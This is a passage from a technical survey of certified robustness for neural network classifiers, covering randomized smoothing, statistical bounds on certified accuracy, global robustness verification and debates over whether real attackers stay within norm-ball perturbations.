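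*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) also allows the distribution to change from one input to another. It requires only that some possible base classifier can still tell distant inputs apart under the noise. Even so, the certifiable L-infinity radius tends to zero as d grows. The same paper reports much better results for L1, where noise spread evenly over a cube works best. For CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3, with base classifiers trained on noisy images, the Laplace-bridged smoothing paper reports certified accuracy of 29.2% for uniform noise and 7.1% for the better of two earlier Laplace methods.

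An L2 ball on ImageNet needs a radius of 12.2 to cover the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. Certifying that radius would require a σ of about 3.2 even if all 100,000 votes agreed, which is more than three times the full range from black to white.

Higher resolution does not necessarily shrink the certified L-infinity radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that a 224 by 224 image stays recognisable under noise that ruins a 56 by 56 version. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels divides the noise by four, so the larger image can tolerate four times as much. Its √d is also four times as large, so the L-infinity radius stays about the same. The theorems rule out a constant radius at a constant noise level, but an image can tolerate more noise when more of its detail is redundant.

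*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) argues that these limits come from the certification method, not from smoothed classifiers themselves. A certificate based only on the vote under one kind of noise must hold for the worst base classifier with that vote, even if the actual classifier has a very different decision boundary. For uniform noise and a cone-shaped boundary, the paper shows that the certificate can become worthless in high dimensions if the cone is narrow enough, even though the classification task is trivial.

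They also tested three CIFAR-10 models and found that, for nearly half of the correctly classified images, the probability of the correct class rose when they widened the noise slightly. This proves that the standard certificate was too small for those images. Measuring the votes under several noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the true value, but the general proof requires a number of distributions that grows exponentially with d. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes a method that adds only one more distribution and can certify L2 radii that grow in proportion to √d. Such a radius would no longer shrink with dimension when converted to L-infinity.

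### Removing the noise before classifying

Because the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, f can be a chain of models. In denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, the first model removes the noise and an ordinary pretrained classifier labels the result. The certificate covers the vote over labels produced by the whole chain.

Carlini and colleagues simplified this in 2022 by using a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, instead of training a denoiser. They match σ to one of the noise levels the diffusion model was trained on and remove all the noise in a single step, since many small steps would be slower and accumulate errors.

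Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) show in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the denoiser's output equals the original image plus σ times the error in its noise estimate. The classifier thus receives images unlike those in its training data, especially at high σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that makes this error as harmful as possible and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images.

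The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at five L2 radii. The figures for Carlini and colleagues are those that Hedayatnia and colleagues report.

| System | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, pretrained classifier, 2022 | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned classifier, 2022 | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
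| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 64% has a standard error of almost 5 points, about as large as its lead over the fine-tuned system of 2022. The gain since 2019 is far too large to be due to sampling error. On CIFAR-10, where they used 500 images, their method certified 46.6% at radius 1, compared with 42.8% for the fine-tuned system. At radius 0.25, it certified 69.6%, less than the 74.9% certified by SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that uses no denoiser and trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier.

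These methods require the same noise level σ for all inputs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets σ vary between inputs. This is valid only if σ is constant throughout the certified ball, so the method uses a second smoothed model to choose σ and certifies that the choice stays the same within some radius of the input. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. The error probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each gets half of the total α of 0.001.

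On ImageNet, this system reached certified accuracy of 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. Ordinary denoised smoothing with σ = 0.5 did better at the first two radii, with 64.4% and 52.4%, but had no certificates at radius 2 because its 10,000 samples limit the certified radius to 3.20σ, or 1.60. Adapting the noise thus lowers certified accuracy by about four points at small radii but allows some certificates at large ones. On CIFAR-10, it also increases the average certification time from 14.07 to 22.58 seconds per image.

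*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reduces the computation instead. It approximates the network near the input by a linear function and calculates the effect of the noise analytically. Certification becomes nearly ten times faster, with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Because Cohen's theorem needs no such approximation, an assessor should ask how the stated error probability accounts for the approximation.

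### Certificates for random noise

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to prove a guarantee about the worst-case change to an input. Other methods use similar samples to bound how often random noise causes an error, which guarantees much less against an attacker.

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, draw N noisy inputs and check that the correct class beats a chosen rival on all of them. If N is at least

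(2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + 1),

the probability that noise puts the rival ahead is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, this takes 25,026 samples, whatever the size of the network. The noise can have any known distribution.

On ReLU networks for handwritten digits, their certified radii were about 7 to 44 times as large as those of *PROVEN*, an earlier probabilistic method that starts from worst-case bounds. But at ε = 0.001, the rival class may score higher on one noisy input in a thousand, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

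The linear classifier at (1, 1) shows how the two kinds of certificate differ. Noise with σ = 0.1 changes its prediction only 0.003% of the time, but an attacker can change it by moving the input 0.41. With σ = 0.4, noise changes the prediction 16% of the time, so a noise certificate with a limit of 1% would fail. The smoothed classifier still has an L2 radius of 0.40, because it predicts by majority vote and most noisy copies still get the right answer.

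### Smoothing compared with deterministic proof

At an L2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing reaches 64% certified accuracy in the small 2025 test, while the best deterministic result is 22.4%. The gap is narrower on CIFAR-10. The Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues, trained with generated images, reaches 68.6% at a radius of 72/255 (about 0.28), and the two smoothing methods reach 69.6% and 74.9% at 0.25.

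Cullen and colleagues note that smoothing works with almost any architecture and that its many network runs can be done in parallel. Deterministic methods restrict the architecture or the training but need no vote when the system is in use. The table covers smoothing with added noise. Variants that randomly transform the input or hide parts of it certify robustness to other kinds of change.

| | Randomized smoothing | Bound propagation and branch and bound | Lipschitz certificates |
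|---|---|---|---|
| Object certified | The ideal vote over noisy copies | The network itself | The network itself |
| Strength | True with a stated probability, usually at least 99.9% per input | Proof, if the verifier is sound | Proof, if the constant is valid |
| Norm | L2 with Gaussian noise, L1 with uniform noise; weak for L-infinity | Mostly L-infinity, and boxes | Mostly L2 |
| Cost of a certificate | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 network runs | From under a second to a time-out | One network run |
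| Cost of a prediction | 100 or more network runs | One network run | One network run |
| Model size | 857 million parameters for the ImageNet denoiser and classifier of Sun and colleagues | Much smaller networks; large ones often time out | Two billion parameters for the largest network of Hu and colleagues |
| Demands on the network | Must classify noisy inputs well | Usually needs certified training | Needs layers with a small, known Lipschitz constant |

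## From certified inputs to inputs nobody tested

A certificate holds at every point of its ball, including points that nobody has run through the network. It also yields a smaller certificate at each of those points. Suppose a centre has a certified radius of 0.5 and another input lies 0.3 away from it. By the triangle inequality, any point within 0.2 of that input is at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 from the centre, so the network gives the same answer there as at the centre. The input therefore has a certified radius of 0.2, without another run of the verifier.

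The inherited radius can be far below the true one. The linear classifier from the earlier sections has an L2 radius of 0.40 at (1, 1). The point (0.9, 0.9) is 0.14 away and inherits a radius of 0.26, which is almost exactly its true distance to the boundary. The point (1.1, 1.1) also inherits 0.26, but it is 0.54 from the boundary.

A certificate guarantees nothing about inputs outside its ball. The value of a set of certificates for future inputs therefore depends on how many of those inputs fall inside the certified balls.

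### How much the balls cover

A 32 by 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 lets each number vary over an interval of at most 16/255, so it fills at most (16/255)^3072, or about 10^-3694, of the space of images. Certifying all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at that radius would raise that bound to about 10^-3689.

Volume exaggerates the problem because nearly all of that space consists of images that look like static. Distances between real images are more informative. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances.

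| Images | Between a test and a training image | Between two training images | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues got these figures after leaving out a few training images, including duplicates with conflicting labels. For SVHN, they removed three of 73,257 images.

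The gaps between classes are wide enough to allow certificates at the usual radius. Two certified balls with different predictions can't overlap, so on CIFAR-10 the closest pair would allow equal radii of up to about 0.106, or 27 brightness levels, and the usual radius is 8 levels. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) reports that half the gap is 3 to 7 times the usual radius. This is too large by a factor of two, because in the table of Yang and colleagues the whole gap is about 3 to 7 times the usual radius for the first three datasets.

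The same gaps suggest that the balls rarely contain another real image. The two closest images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, and most images are much farther from their nearest neighbour. So even if every test image were certified at radius 0.3, no ball would contain another test image.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, report that certified balls around the MNIST training images cover 0% of the test images. In their example, a handwritten 1 from the training set has an adversarial example 0.2 away, so its certified radius must be less than 0.2. The test image whose nearest training image is this 1 is more than 0.2 away, so the certified ball can't include it.

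A developer also cannot assume that an image outside every certified ball has the same label as the nearest certified image. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the other images of its own class.

Yang and colleagues prove that a network can in principle be robust at all natural images. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible image is both correct and robust up to radius r at every natural image. But building it would require knowing every possible image of each class. The networks they trained for robustness did much better under attack on training images than on test images. Certificates at training inputs are therefore a poor guide to other inputs, and developers should measure certified accuracy on images not used in training.

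### From a random sample to the average input

Certified accuracy on a random test sample supports a claim about inputs outside the sample, although it is a claim about their average. Mangal and colleagues prove the main step as their Theorem 5.3. Let an input x come from some distribution, and let an attacker add any change of size at most ε. Then

expected accuracy under attack ≥ probability that the network is correct at x and has a certificate of radius ε there.

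If the network is correct at x and has a certificate there, no permitted change to x can alter its answer. That answer stays correct only if the true label does not change either, so the theorem assumes that the true label is constant within ε of every natural input. It also assumes that natural inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart, but this follows from the first assumption. If two such inputs were closer, the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need two labels.

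The assumption about labels can fail. In an experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, it failed for most of the digits that a researcher altered by hand within an L-infinity radius of 0.4. Without the assumption, the theorem's bound still applies to the share of inputs on which the model keeps its original correct answer, but not to the model's accuracy on the altered images.

The right-hand side of the inequality is an average over all inputs, which a developer has to estimate from a sample. Mangal and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. With n independent inputs and 95% confidence, the true share is at least

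sample share − √(ln(1/0.05) / 2n).

If 6,000 of 10,000 test inputs are both correct and certified, the subtracted term is √(2.996/20,000) ≈ 0.012, so certified accuracy over the whole distribution is at least 58.8%. Small samples give much weaker bounds.

| Test inputs | Correct and certified | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 47.8% |
| 500 | 300 | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 56.1% |
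| 10,000 | 6,000 | 58.8% |

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, so it is slightly loose for a simple count. An exact binomial calculation raises the last bound to about 59.2%. The 64% that Hedayatnia and colleagues reported from 100 ImageNet images gives a Hoeffding bound of only 51.8%.

An ordinary attack test allows the same arithmetic, but the result covers only the attacks in the test.

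The 58.8% applies to inputs overall, and the chance of being safe can be much lower for a particular kind of input. The network might nearly always get stop signs in fog wrong, for example. If stop signs make up 5% of inputs, the network could be vulnerable at every one of them and still reach 60% overall. A developer who needs a claim about stop signs has to sample stop signs, and 500 of them would give a margin of 5.5 percentage points.

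The theorem also assumes that the attacker alters inputs as they arrive but doesn't choose which ones arrive. An attacker who can choose which photograph to submit will submit one that the network doesn't handle robustly. The average is then irrelevant, because the attacker needs only one vulnerable input.

Finally, the test inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose a network has 70% certified accuracy by day and 30% at night. Its certified accuracy is 50% on a test set with equal numbers of day and night inputs, but only 38% in use if 80% of the inputs come at night. The developer can correct for this if they know the proportions in use and the test set contains both conditions. If 20% of future inputs come from conditions that the test set lacks, such as snow, the bound of 58.8% falls to 0.8 × 58.8% ≈ 47%, because the developer has to count all those inputs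 as failures.

### Training the same network again

These bounds apply to one fixed set of weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested what happens when a developer trains the same design again with a different random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other random choices.

Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in NASA images of the surface of Mars. They stopped training when accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a network's results on the first 50 images and on the other 50.

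| Images | L-infinity radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 98.9% |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 96.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 83.4% |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 31.1% |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 73.3% |

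The accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, so it gave almost no indication of how many images the verifier could certify. Retraining a network therefore invalidates its certified accuracy, even if the code, data and ordinary accuracy stay the same.

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness of 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points without confidence intervals. They conclude that these improvements are unconvincing because the spread across seeds is larger. The comparison is suggestive, but they used ordinary training, while most of those papers train networks specifically for certification, which may reduce the spread. Le and Cao also chose radii at which the share of certified images falls from high to low, where small differences between networks have the largest effect.

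The low correlation on the Mars images is weaker evidence than it appears. With only 50 images, chance can move a network's result by about 7 points, more than the 5.9-point spread between networks at radius 0.0006. The test may be too small to rank ten similar networks. On MNIST, where the networks differed much more, the ranking held up well.

A developer may still train ten networks and deploy the best one, but the bound must account for the selection. With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence for all ten networks at once, the Hoeffding margin grows from 1.2 to 1.6 points. The developer can avoid this correction by measuring the chosen network again on fresh images.

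### Certifying every answer, with a band of abstention

A system that certifies each input as it arrives doesn't have to rely on an average, because any answer it gives has its own certificate. Mangal and colleagues recommend Lipschitz certificates for this because a developer can compute the Lipschitz constant once, before deployment.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the check into the network. They add an extra class, ⊥, which means "not certified". If the network predicts class j, the score of ⊥ is

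y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε),

where yᵢ is the score of class i and Kᵢ is its Lipschitz constant. Within a distance of ε, a rival's score can rise by at most Kᵢε and the predicted class's score can fall by at most Kⱼε. If the predicted class still beats ⊥, no rival can overtake it.

For the linear classifier, let the score of A be (3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5)/2 and the score of B its negative, so that both constants are 2.5. With ε = 0.3, the scores at (1, 1) are 1 for A, −1 for B and −1 + 5 × 0.3 = 0.5 for ⊥, so the network answers A. At (0.9, 0.9), the scores are 0.65, −0.65 and 0.85, so the network abstains.

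The network abstains, returning ⊥, everywhere within 0.3 of the boundary, which creates a band 0.6 wide. Two inputs that get different answers other than ⊥ must lie on opposite sides of the band, so they are at least 0.6 apart. This is a workable form of global robustness, in which no two inputs closer than a set distance get different answers unless one is ⊥. It holds for every input, whatever distribution the input comes from.

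A network that always abstains also satisfies this definition. The developer therefore still needs a test sample, subject to all the conditions in the previous sections, to measure how often the network answers and how often it is right. Leino and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 63% for handwritten digits at an L2 radius of 1.58.

To keep abstentions rare, Leino and colleagues use ordinary training with ⊥ as a class that is never the right answer, which penalises the network for uncertifiable predictions as well as wrong ones. They also prove that using a single constant for the whole input space need not be wasteful, even though the scores change more slowly in some places than in others. If a network can certify a finite set of points with separate local constants, some classifier with the same predictions can certify them all with one global constant. That classifier's score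 grows steadily with distance from the boundary. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a classifier.

### Proving global robustness of a finished network

Verifying global robustness after training is much harder than verifying robustness in one ball. A local verifier compares one changing input with a fixed centre, while a global verifier must consider every pair of nearby inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) states the problem for a box of inputs, using two parameters, ε for the inputs and δ for the outputs.

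Bounding the output separately for each of the two inputs ignores how close the inputs are. For example, 3x₁ + 4x₂ ranges from 0 to 7 when x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so separate bounds allow the two outputs to differ by as much as 7. But if neither coordinate differs by more than 0.01 between the two inputs, the outputs differ by at most 0.07.

TwoSafe, the tool in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, keeps this information by tracking the difference between the two inputs through the network, along with bounds for each input. Earlier tools for this kind of global robustness could handle about 15 ReLU neurons. TwoSafe handles wide networks with up to 500 neurons, networks with six layers of 50 neurons, and up to 561 input features. Its test cases include a network that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activities from wearable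 sensors.

Earlier work required that no small change could turn a confident prediction into a different one. TwoSafe reports that even networks that seem secure can fail this test, and weakens it so that two nearby inputs must get the same answer only if the network is confident about both. A small change can then turn a confident answer into a different, unconfident one. This is acceptable if a person reviews unconfident answers, but not if the system acts on all of them.

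### Covering a small domain with boxes

If a network has only a few inputs, a developer can divide the whole domain into boxes and run a local verifier on each. For the linear classifier with both inputs between 0 and 1, the domain is a square that can be divided into 100 boxes with sides of 0.1. The prediction is constant in 87 of them. The decision boundary crosses or touches the other 13, so no verifier can certify them. With 10,000 boxes, only 133 remain uncertified, and the certified share is 98.7%. If the system abstains in those boxes, every answer it gives has a certificate, and no statistical argument is needed.

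The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Ten intervals per dimension give a million boxes for six dimensions and 10^784 for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. A verifier can use large boxes where the prediction is stable and split only the others, but covering the input space is still infeasible for images.

Balls around collected data don't replace a full covering of the input space, even when the network has few inputs. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) illustrates this with ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The situations where the right advice is "weak left" form an irregular region, and boxes around three reference points cover only small parts of it.

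*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) shows how difficult it can be to verify even a very small network over a whole domain. The paper models centimetre-sized drones that glide like the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. The controller is a network with six inputs, describing the drone's speed, rotation, pitch and position, and three layers of six, four and one neurons. Every half second, the controller shifts the drone's centre of mass to keep it on a straight descending path.

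Kessler and colleagues checked some properties over the whole box of values in the training data, including that the controller always pitches the drone down when it is more than a certain distance above the path. The verifier could prove this only for distances of at least 46 for an ordinary network, 30 for an adversarially trained one and 27 for the best network trained on the property itself. For a drone below the path, the minimum distance was 42 for every network. The horizontal positions in the data span only about 41 in the same units, so they consider the guarantees too weak to be useful.

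They had more success with small balls around the training points, each of which needs its own proof. With inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, they checked whether the output stayed within 0.01 of its original value. At an L-infinity radius of 0.001, the verifier proved this for 17.0% of the points with the ordinary network and 23.9% with the adversarially trained one. At radius 0.01, the figure for the adversarially trained network fell to 13.6%.

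These balls cover very little of the domain. The training data came from nine simulated flights with 24 control decisions each, which gives 216 points. A ball of radius 0.01 fills at most 0.02^6 of a six-dimensional box, so even 216 certified balls would cover about a hundred-millionth of the box.

Kessler and colleagues also verified the controller together with the equations of flight. They proved that, with the adversarially trained network, the drone is within 2 units of the path after 20 seconds. The proof covers a range of starting heights but only one value for each of the other five inputs, so it doesn't apply to a drone that starts slightly faster. Even with only the height varying, they had to split its range into smaller parts, and some calculations took more than eight hours.

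### Regions defined by the network's own neurons

Geng and colleagues replace norm balls with regions that depend on how the network processes an input. For each digit, they record an activation pattern, which lists the neurons that are nearly always on and those that are nearly always off for training images of that digit. They use Marabou, an existing verifier, to prove that the network assigns that digit to every input that follows the pattern.

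Verified activation patterns from the training images covered up to 84% of the MNIST test images, compared with 0% for norm balls. Each pattern covers a large region because two images can be far apart in pixels and still activate the same neurons.

This guarantee differs from local robustness because a slight change can switch a neuron and move an image out of its pattern, where the proof doesn't apply. To cover an attacker who alters the image, the verifier still has to check a ball around it. Geng and colleagues also check balls restricted to inputs that follow the pattern. These can be up to ten times as large on CIFAR-10, but the proof doesn't cover changes that break the pattern.

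A pattern can also include images of the wrong digit. One test image with the label 7 follows the verified pattern for 1, so the network is guaranteed to classify it as a 1. Stricter patterns reduce such errors but cover fewer images. When a pattern for 0 contained only neurons that behaved the same way for every training image of a 0, 967 of 980 test images of a 0 followed it, along with 20 images of other digits. Lowering the requirement to 99% of training images added neurons to the pattern, and these numbers fell to 775 and 1.

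### Reusing proofs between inputs

Two balls that don't overlap may produce similar neuron values deep inside the network, and a verifier can use this to save time. Fischer and colleagues introduced this idea, called shared certificates, in 2022. The verifier first finds a template, a set of intervals for the neurons of some middle layer, and proves that all values within them lead to the same answer. For a new ball, it calculates bounds only up to that layer. If these bounds fit inside the template, the earlier proof covers the remaining layers.

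The work saved depends on where the template is and how often new balls match it. Suppose a network has seven layers that each take the same work to verify, the template sits after the third, and 85% of new balls match. The verifier then avoids 0.85 × 4/7 ≈ 49% of the work, minus the work of making and checking templates. It must still process each new ball through the first three layers, so sharing reduces the work of certification but doesn't certify an input that nobody has submitted.

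BaVerLy, the verifier in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, shares work among the inputs in a given test set. It groups inputs that activate similar neurons, processes their balls separately up to a middle layer, and then processes the whole group together. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy removes the ball most likely to be responsible, checks it alone, and continues with the rest. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying each ball separately, and at best 4.1 times as fast, cutting the total from 24 hours to 6.

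Sharing can also waste time, as Das, Ugare and colleagues found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (August 2026). A template has to allow for every neuron that is undecided in any of the proofs it replaces. If different proofs have different undecided neurons, a template wide enough for all of them gives bounds too loose to prove anything. With templates at fixed layers, verification ran up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks but up to 14% slower on others, where almost nothing matched a template.

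Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, tries a sample of 200 proofs per image, then decides whether to use templates and, if so, where to put them. It was 1.13 times as fast on average as the fixed-layer method, and where templates didn't help, it was only 1.6% slower on average than without sharing. Das and colleagues shared proofs only between different changes to the same image. They leave sharing between images, which would matter most for a large test set, to future work.

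## Whether real attackers stay inside a norm ball

Every guarantee so far assumes that changes to an input stay inside the perturbation set. Sensor noise nearly always stays inside it if the developer has measured the noise well. An attacker has no reason to stay inside it unless the task forces small changes, and critics argue that most real systems impose no such limit.

### What an attacker may submit

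Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make the critics' fullest case in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty papers on defences shared a set of rules in which the attacker receives a random input, may add a change of norm at most ε, and wins if the classifier then makes a mistake. They looked for real products whose attackers would follow these rules, and sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

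| The attacker may submit | Starting input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change that nobody can notice | Given | None found |
| Any change that keeps the content | Given | Pirates streaming a boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | Attacker's choice | A banned person disguising their face to pass a camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries the required content | Attacker's choice | Spam and malware |
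| Anything at all | Attacker's choice | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The norm ball is closest to the top row, the only row without a convincing example. Attackers often benefit from subtlety because it may delay detection. But if a subtle change fails, they can make a larger one or start from a different input. The pirates, for example, crop the picture or re-film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the changes.

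A norm ball also poorly describes the changes in the top row. A one-pixel shift of a photograph is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in every common norm.

In the last three rows, the ball has no natural centre. For example, a spammer writes a message from scratch, so there is no original message to centre the ball on. If the message gets through, a certificate around it proves only that the filter would make the same mistake on similar messages.

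Many papers give the example of a stop sign altered slightly to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either attack requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some over.

### The price in ordinary errors

The simplest attack in the paper, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, is to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs and wait for a mistake. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes this attack easier. De Palma's certifiable CIFAR-10 network for radius 8/255, for example, misclassified about twice as many unaltered images as its adversarially trained teacher.

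Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended model beats an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. The same calculation works for De Palma's networks at radius 2/255. Counting only proven accuracy on attacked inputs, the certifiable network gains 63.2 percentage points there and loses 6.7 points on the rest. It comes out ahead if attacks make up more than

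6.7 / (6.7 + 63.2) ≈ 10%

of inputs. At 8/255, the threshold is about 39%.

This calculation gives the teacher no credit for unproved robustness. The teacher was more accurate than the certifiable network on unaltered images and, at both radii, under the attacks De Palma ran. A developer who believes those attacks are close to the worst case would never choose the certifiable network for its accuracy.

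Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this argument. He points out that attackers care whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Errors caused by small adversarial changes have all these properties, so they can be more dangerous than their rarity among natural inputs suggests.

### What attackers of deployed systems do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

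The researchers then examined the logs of a security company's phishing detector, which combines several image classifiers. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that could plausibly be adversarial examples. The most common tricks were altering the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23), cropping (20) and leaving the name out (16). Phishers have used similar methods against text recognition for decades.

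These changes need not stay inside a norm ball. Removing a black logo from a white page, for instance, changes some pixels by the full brightness range, so no useful L-infinity ball contains the result.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out gradient-based attacks, since only the attackers know how they made the pages. Their sample also contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain. An optimised attack can make a classifier confident in the wrong answer, and the analysts would never have seen such a page. The study is good evidence that simple tricks work, but much weaker evidence that attackers don't use sophisticated ones.

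The paper also analyses a 2021 competition in which contestants altered the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners needed only 320 queries and relied on their knowledge of web code. Each page had to look the same as before in a browser, but the rules did not limit how much of the code contestants could change. An invisible change therefore need not have a small norm in the input that the classifier receives.

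Later papers add little independent evidence. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) showed users pages from the same set of 100 and repeats that nobody can verify the attackers' methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers cannot see the gradients of a network intrusion detector and are more likely to make simple, blind changes. However, it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues to support its claim that real cases are lacking.

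Apruzzese and colleagues give a more general, economic explanation, arguing that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. If so, their behaviour in 2022 reflects that year's prices and defences, and could change if a detector stopped blurred logos or if software made optimised attacks cheap.

### The "security theater" argument

Cullen and colleagues warned in their 2025 position paper that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They worry about how people understand the word "guarantee". Someone who believes a model is certifiably robust may see no need for other protection, even though an L-p certificate is unlikely to cover rotations and cannot show whether a received input is already an attack. They also repeat the warning that published certificates can help attackers.

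They argue that the partial protection a certificate offers can be worse than none, because false confidence in it draws attention away from other defences and from improving the model.

This is a prediction about people, and the paper doesn't measure how users interpret certificates. It points instead to early research on what users expect from the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data with random noise. The warning applies most strongly to a product sold as "certified against adversarial attack", and less to a certificate that names its norm, radius and attacker.

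### The case for norm balls

Mangal and colleagues know these criticisms and still defend norm balls, for several reasons.

They regard robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a network that fails in a small ball is unsafe against both. They also see such failures as a sign of faulty reasoning, an argument that applies even if nobody attacks the model. In their example, a model calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. The tennis ball is the wrong evidence, and so is a meaningless pattern of pixel changes that flips the answer.

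The security argument depends on whether the attacker can reach every point in the ball. Mangal and colleagues mention the complaint that norm balls assume complete control over the input. Someone who uploads an image file has that control, so robustness in the ball is a sound minimum requirement against them. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't set each pixel of the camera's picture separately. A network might withstand every possible sticker and still fail somewhere in the norm ball.

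Their next reason is that no later attack can overturn a valid certificate, so certificates end the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others break it. The history supports them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defeated seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that such tailored attacks have bypassed over 50 published defences. Testing remains unreliable, and according to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), evaluations of attack methods still often have methodological flaws.

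Attacks outside the ball can still break defences that hold inside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which had survived many attempts to break it within an L-infinity radius of 0.3. Accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker could change the background without limit but had to leave the digit alone. Another attack drew a random straight line across the image and typically needed six tries to cause an error. The defence relied on adversarial training and had no certificates, but certificates at radius 0.3 would not have covered these changes.

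Finally, Mangal and colleagues argue that methods built for norm balls carry over to other sets. Rotating an image changes many pixels by large amounts, but the rotation depends on only one number, the angle. A developer can limit the angle and use a verifier to cover the whole interval, which is a ball in one dimension. An existing certificate for pixel changes does not cover rotations, however, so the proof has to be redone for angles. Mangal and colleagues also doubt that anyone can formally define "looks the same" in general, a question the next section discusses.

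### Whether robustness itself carries over

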